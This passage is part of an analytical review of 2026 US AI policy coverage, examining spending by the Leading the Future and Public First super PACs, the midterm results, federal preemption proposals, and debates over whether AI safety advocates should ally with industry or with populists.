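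Some of Bores's allies think the attacks helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Their view is plausible, since the attacks brought him publicity and donors. But Encode campaigns for AI regulation, and an obscure candidate in a field of nine could have risen anyway.

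Irwin's prediction about other Democrats was wrong. Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies, and by October many Democrats were campaigning against the industry. Fortune (2026) had concluded just after the primary that AI companies were getting "very little in return" for their spending.

### Money raised, spent and left

Published totals for the two networks vary widely, partly because some include non-profits and others cover only what super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission.

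| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Reported fundraising | Over $100m | $80m |
| Spent by late June 2026 | About $22m | About $28m |
| Spent on the general election by late October | $7.4m | About $1m |
| Left in October | $20m to $34m | Unknown |

The June figures come from Transformer's tracker, which Fortune used, and include smaller groups on each side. They are consistent with Sledge's count of $50.7 million for the two networks in the primaries. By late October, the networks had spent another $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Leading the Future accounted for $7.4 million of that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) put combined crypto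 and AI spending at $250 million, and her tracker put the AI share at $79 million. The AI share is higher than the two networks' total because other AI groups also spent money and spending continued until the vote.

Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, according to Hashim and Irwin. Its general election spending eventually reached about $10 million, so its final total was probably a little over $31 million. In March it had planned to spend $125 million.

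Its income is harder to determine. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz eventually gave $25 million each, and the Brockmans together gave another $25 million, for a total of $75 million. Adding up the receipts of the network's committees would count some money twice, because the main super PAC had transferred $20 million to its two affiliates by July, Axios reported. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Subtracting that balance and the candidate spending from the $75 million leaves more than $20 million unexplained. Staff, consultants and polling would account for some of it. Sledge also found that the network had routed over $30 million through new Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

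Public First's remaining money is unknown because its parent is a non-profit that doesn't have to publish its balance during a campaign.

### A failing super PAC?

In their October article, Hashim and Irwin judged that Leading the Future was "in dire straits". It had reported no new donations for the third quarter. An aide to Ron Conway, one of its founding donors, said Conway regretted giving, and Brockman had withdrawn his second donation. Leading the Future had even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act. Meanwhile, new safety PACs were appearing, including Tomorrow Together, which announced $4 million in spending.

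The fundraising evidence is strong, but Hashim's main explanation, that the network had misread a public that wanted regulation, is less certain. Sledge took a similar view. He found that only 5 per cent of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and campaign finance experts told him that the networks had pulled back because AI was so unpopular. But Leading the Future had favoured safe candidates since March, before most of that backlash. On The Intercept's podcast, Sledge suggested another possible motive, which is that a few grateful members of Congress can be enough to stop a bill. Losing the close races matters less if that was the aim.

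### The November results

Democrats won a landslide in November 2026. Leading the Future spent heavily on only one competitive general election race, backing Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Graham according to Stan, or nearly $4.1 million according to White.

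Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, wrote that industry PACs had failed while safety PACs "won big". That overstates the safety PACs' success. Public First spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, who lost his Colorado seat to Manny Rutinel, and Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout. But Public First had also put $960,000 into the primary campaign of Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican who lost in November in a district redrawn to favour his party. Stan cited a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost. In a landslide, a candidate's party explains the result more simply than the source of the ads does. None of these tallies measures the effect of the money, which would require comparing candidates who received it with similar candidates who didn't.

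The ballot measures are clearer evidence because people voted directly on a question about AI. Voters in 40 of 41 places opposed unchecked data centre building, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). These votes were about data centres, with their noise and power bills, so they don't show what the same people think about testing frontier models.

Few voters chose candidates mainly because of AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites two October polls. In a New York Times/Siena poll that let people answer in their own words, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, against 22 per cent for the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent picked AI as the country's most important problem. These polls measure how much people care about AI compared with other issues, not whether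 they want it regulated, and voters who strongly favour regulation may still base their vote on something else, such as food prices.

Campaigns acted as if AI mattered more than that. The House Democrats' campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its online guidance for allied groups in almost half of the key battleground races. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, just ahead of crime. Hashim and colleagues thought AI was adding to wider worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. That seems right, though the ads are only evidence of what strategists believed, and strategists can misjudge what moves voters.

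### Preemption after the election

Federal preemption is still only a proposal in December 2026. Largely as Hashim predicted after the defence bill failed, the leading proposals now offer federal rules in exchange for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that in June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft framework that would override state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

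In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traced it to a broader bill, the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that its sponsors wanted uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state laws. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor.

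Hashim now expects Congress to pass something stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption. Election-night results suggested Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to reach 60, and then Trump's signature. The forecast is bold, and Hashim misjudged the moratorium vote by a day. Irwin was more cautious two days later in Transformer's post-election briefing. She expected Democrats to split between those who want moratoriums on data centres, those who want audits of frontier models and those who would start with basic disclosure rules. A party insider told her there was "no plan".

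## How it argues safety advocates should treat industry and populists

AI safety advocates have argued for years about which allies to choose. Hashim, who considers himself a safety advocate, has taken sides in several opinion pieces.

### Big Tech as the common enemy

Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* was published when the newsletter launched in 2024. At the time, researchers who study present harms from AI, such as biased algorithms, were accusing people worried about future catastrophe of hijacking the policy debate. Hashim named two of these critics: Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

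He argued that both camps want regulation and that both had supported the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order on AI. The tech industry lobbies against regulation with far more money than either camp has, and their quarrel makes that lobbying easier. He concluded that they should stop fighting each other and take on the industry together.

The first two premises are fairly solid. Lobbying filings support the second, though they leave the size of the gap uncertain. Hashim also cited a finding by the watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory that two-thirds of the meetings members of the European Parliament held on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations.

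There is much less evidence that the quarrel helps industry. Hashim quoted Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, who wanted people to worry about "current problems" instead of "speculative future risks", and asked whether Meta was stoking the infighting on purpose. But Clegg's example of a current problem was labelling AI-generated content, and Meta may have preferred rules that were cheap to follow. As evidence that the tactic was working, Hashim cited Senator Todd Young, who had become wary of "constraining innovation". That may show that lobbying works, but Young did not mention any split among advocates.

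The essay also doesn't fully answer Raji and Venkatasubramanian's complaint, which Hashim summarised as being that a focus on speculative risks "distracts from present-day harms". Testing whether models help with bioweapons does nothing for someone whose job application was rejected by a biased program. Legislators have limited time, so two groups that both want regulation can still compete over which rules come first.

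Other critics deny that the danger is real. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, calls talk of superintelligence "speculative hype" and notes that SpaceX used it to attract investors. If she is right, a joint campaign about extinction would help advertise AI companies' products. But the danger is harder to dismiss than it was in 2024. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, note that Anthropic now says AI leads more than a quarter of its research and development. Safety advocates had warned about AI that speeds up its own development.

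### Anthropic and the charge of regulatory capture

Hashim wrote that everyone "except the tech companies" agreed that AI systems needed mandatory evaluations. The essay did not mention Anthropic, which later endorsed California's SB 53 and gave $20 million to Public First Action. By September 2026, Hashim and colleagues were reporting that the leaders of all the major AI companies had called for slower development and urgent federal legislation.

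Opponents of regulation explain this as regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself, often by supporting requirements that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. In October 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published a speech about his fears of systems "that we do not fully understand". In response, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

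In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". Albergotti also cited the safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's staff were sincere but thought the company made it seem acceptable for anyone to build dangerous AI.

A company can sincerely believe in a danger and still prefer rules that suit it, so it is more useful to look at who has to comply than at whether the company is sincere. SB 53 puts its main duties on the largest developers, including Anthropic, which makes it a poor way to crush startups. The same is true of a federal draft from June 2026, which applies its requirements to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

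A more plausible worry is that AI companies support weak rules to prevent strong ones. *I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) makes this case from the left. The writer ran Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign for mayor of New York and now advises Guardrails Alliance. The post calls a bill Anthropic circulated in 2026 "milquetoast" and argues that any rule strong enough to reduce existential risk would also cut profits, so no frontier company will support it.

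*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are also using the capture charge for political ends, by promoting the idea that safety warnings are a paid campaign, perhaps on behalf of the big AI companies. This is a reason to check the charge carefully, but it doesn't make the charge false.

### Trading state laws for a federal one

In October 2025, between the two defeats of preemption in Congress, two writers proposed that safety advocates accept some preemption in return for a federal law on frontier AI.

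In *Be It Enacted*, a post on Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, drafted a federal bill. Companies that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce the risks of frontier models. Developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend their models to behave, including any changes for children. In exchange, for three years states could not pass laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. General laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would still apply. The federal transparency rules would remain in force after the ban on state laws expired. Ball thought it was too early to know what rules AI needed, and that a large number of state laws would hold the technology back.

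In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, explained why safety advocates should want a preemption deal. He expected that as AI spread, voters would care about jobs and children, not frontier safety. Unions and child-safety groups would therefore dominate the coalition against the industry, and they would have little reason to fight for other groups' provisions. If a bill close to passing needed a concession to win someone over, negotiators could easily drop the provisions on catastrophic risk.

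Leicht thinks super PACs would make this worse. Leading the Future could call congressional offices and warn them not to talk to safety groups, and many would comply because frontier safety wins few votes. The same threat wouldn't work against groups campaigning for children. The industry's allies were also losing public support, so both sides had reason to settle early.

Leicht wanted better terms than Ball was offering, such as light testing before release or basic rules for the largest developers. He also wanted the talks to start in private, so safety groups would not have to break with their allies before a deal looked likely.

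Hashim called the plan "a terrible idea" in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. He said Ball and Leicht were both urging safety advocates to abandon their coalition. This is unfair to Ball, whose post doesn't discuss coalitions. Leicht accepted that a deal would lose safety groups some goodwill, though he hoped to avoid an open betrayal.

Hashim first replied that the super PAC threat was overstated because there was little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. The 2026 results largely support him on elections, but Leicht was more concerned with frightened congressional offices. In July 2026, Leicht claimed in *The Flood*, without giving names, that congressional leaders were encouraging members not to take a stand on AI at all. He blames the spending fights between the two sides, so if he is right, the safety PACs helped cause the problem.

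Hashim also thought the deal couldn't pass. Preemption had failed to get 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60 next time. Democrats would demand exemptions, and each exemption would lose Republican votes. That November, Charlie Bullock of LawAI argued that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators and would therefore have to offer some substantive federal policy in return. But the earlier failure is only partly relevant, because the moratorium gave safety advocates nothing in exchange.

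Hashim's last reply was that a deal would confirm the suspicion that safety advocates were "in bed with industry", and that the allies they had dropped would not come back for the next fight. He agreed with Leicht that frontier safety would probably be drowned out in the coming years, but drew the opposite conclusion, that a group expecting to get weaker needs its allies more. This is his best argument, and keeping the talks secret, as Leicht proposed, doesn't solve the problem. Allies who discovered the talks would probably feel more betrayed than allies who had been told.

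### What Hashim offered instead

Hashim proposed a federal law that would set transparency rules and give a firm legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models. The law might also make testing mandatory. In return, Congress would preempt state laws only on those frontier safety issues.

Safety advocates would give up their own state laws under the offer, but their allies' laws would be unaffected. California could still regulate chatbots for children, but it could no longer strengthen SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which was unsigned at the time, might never have taken effect. If the federal law turned out to be weak, or a later administration didn't enforce it, states could not fill the gap.

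Hashim thought this version "could actually pass". He didn't explain how it would get 60 votes, and his own objection to the broader deal applies here too. States had passed very few frontier safety laws by then, and many of the state laws the industry disliked covered other subjects, so it would gain little from preempting only frontier safety laws.

Leicht's later essays continue the argument, though they do not answer Hashim by name. In *The Night Before Preemption*, he conceded that delay was hurting the industry but denied that it helped safety advocates. Delay could block preemption, he wrote, but it would not produce a safety law, because politicians could choose from plenty of popular anti-AI laws that did nothing about frontier risk. In *A Coalition For The Future*, he reported that few people he met at The Curve, a conference for rival factions in AI policy, would have refused the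 bargain if they could simply enact it. He blamed the lack of a deal on distrust left over from fights such as the one over SB 1047.

The Great American AI Act, the Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026, tested both positions. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, its main provisions would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risk, report incidents and undergo outside audits, with penalties for breaking the rules. For three years, the draft would also preempt state laws on how companies develop AI models, but not laws on how people use them.

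Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* called the draft bill "the best, most serious AI safety bill yet". Hashim particularly liked the audits, which would assess whether a company's precautions were adequate, not only whether it had kept its promises. He worried that the preemption clause might override some child-safety laws and would stop states from strengthening their rules on frontier AI. He took seriously Leicht's argument that waiting for a better bill could be very damaging. He didn't say whether advocates should accept the draft, and thought the question might not matter because Democrats and senior Republicans were both likely to block it.

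Writing for LawAI, Bullock was more definite, calling the draft the best federal framework so far but saying it "should not be passed" without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. Hashim had proposed something close to this in October. Some safety groups were much more hostile. In *The Flood*, Leicht complained that Americans for Responsible Innovation had run ads against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety rules and ended with a vigil for dead children. He thought the group's promises to its allies had left it unable to bargain.

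Each man has been partly right so far. After safety advocates refused a deal, the terms on offer improved from Ball's disclosure rules to mandatory audits, an improvement Leicht had not expected. But Congress still hasn't passed any of it, and Leicht had warned that a coalition good at stopping laws would struggle to write one.

### Joining the populists

The public anger that both men had predicted led to a bill in Congress in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the AI Data Center Moratorium Act in late March. It would ban the construction of data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share its economic gains and stop it from raising electricity prices. The ban would probably also slow the development of frontier models, which need enormous amounts of computing power.

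In *AI populism's safety problem*, published that April, Hashim called the bill badly thought out. It didn't define "safe" or "effective". It relied on export controls to stop AI development from moving to countries with weaker rules, which he considered a stopgap, and it included nothing about reaching an international treaty. He gave it virtually no chance of becoming law and was more interested in who had shaped it.

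Hashim concluded that existential risk was "a very junior partner" in the coalition. Environmental and labour groups have more members and bigger lobbies, so they tend to win when priorities conflict. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when he announced the bill, while Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" for deepfakes, electricity costs and immigration enforcement. Hashim expected her to succeed Sanders as leader of the populist left and wondered whether the movement would still talk about extinction risk under her. Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir had also accused established safety groups of "coziness" with AI development.

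Even so, Hashim didn't want safety advocates to walk away from the populist coalition. He thought that strong expert-designed regulation had little chance in current politics and that populism "may be the only way" for existential risk to get a hearing. He thought this would work only if the coalition came to care about both present and catastrophic harms, and he found its foundations "shaky".

One reader replied that the two causes were compatible, since people can want cheap electricity or a secure job and also want to prevent extinction. The reader said the two sides lacked trust, which safety advocates could earn by supporting demands that mattered to the left. The reader added that AI money in primaries was destroying that trust, and cited the progressive Nida Allam's defeat by Valerie Foushee, whom Public First had backed.

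In one of Transformer's longer arguments about appealing to the public, *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Alys Key compared AI safety with the climate movement. Working quietly with officials had produced Biden's executive order and Britain's AI Security Institute, but Trump had since rescinded the order. Cathy Rogers, of the research group Social Change Lab, told Key that climate groups with very different methods could work together because they all wanted to limit warming. People angry about AI have no such shared goal. A Hollywood writer, a resident fighting a data centre and a researcher worried about superintelligence may each want something that the other two don't care about.

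Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued more firmly for a broad movement. It was published in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The article proposed organised politics as a better outlet for people's fear and anger than violence. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said protests about jobs, children and surveillance were about "symptoms" of one problem, the unaccountable power of AI executives and investors. McCoy argued that Congress would legislate for whichever groups turned up, so safety advocates should be among them.

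The article argued that safety advocates should join forces with more popular causes, citing a poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group. But the poll equally supports Leicht's fear that those causes would take over. Whether they would depends on whether safety advocates have something their partners need, such as money or expertise, and can withhold it when a bill leaves them out.

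In September 2025, Leicht had also argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that useful AI policy changes as the technology does, but mass movements don't change their demands easily. A movement built on pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would already have been obsolete. Voters also can't see the risk of extinction fall, so a movement has no obvious way to tell whether it is succeeding. Leicht warned too that politicians would dismiss real public concern if they learned that safety funders had organised it. He preferred small groups with a narrow purpose, such as Encode, which began as a youth organisation.

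A reader of the "normies" article objected on Transformer's site that McCoy's causes are not the same. Breaking up the power of AI executives wouldn't necessarily stop a system from escaping its operators' control, and a publicly owned laboratory could lose control of one too. The objection is sound, but coalition partners don't need to agree on the problem if they want the same law. A data centre ban could serve both purposes for a while, though a law that only lowered electricity bills would not.

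Public opinion has also moved in Hashim's favour. By September 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would "destroy humanity", according to a poll cited by Hashim and colleagues. Few of them based their vote on it two months later, but a populist politician who raises extinction no longer has to introduce the idea.

### Opposing lobbying or opposing companies

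Hashim has consistently told safety advocates to side with other people who want regulation, even when those people care about different harms. But his view of the advocates' strength has changed. In October 2025 he told them they were "negotiating from a position of strength", and six months later he called them a junior partner. Both can be true, because a small group can help to block a law and still have little say over what replaces it. However, that distinction is Leicht's, and it weakens Hashim's case for expecting good terms later.

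He has also wavered on what kind of law to hope for. His counter-offer in 2025 was expert-designed regulation. In April 2026 he called it "optimistic, if not naive" to bet on that kind of regulation, but in June he praised a bill of that kind.

The larger ambiguity is whether the enemy is the industry's lobbying or the companies themselves. Most of the 2024 essay attacks lobbying against regulation, which a person can oppose while welcoming Anthropic's support for a particular bill, but the title names "Big Tech" itself as the enemy. Many of the people Hashim now wants as allies also see the companies that way. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, complained to Key that some safety advocates still see certain AI companies as "good guys" when all of them are in the same race. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry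 to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement, where Hashim used to work, has grown too close to the companies to lead the opposition.

Someone who opposes only the lobbying can take Anthropic's money, work with its staff and judge each bill by its text, while someone who opposes the companies themselves would refuse the money and distrust any bill they endorsed. Hashim's praise for the Great American AI Act fits the first position, but his interest in populism draws him towards people who hold the second. He has not said what safety groups should do if Anthropic backs a strong testing law and the populists reject it for that reason.
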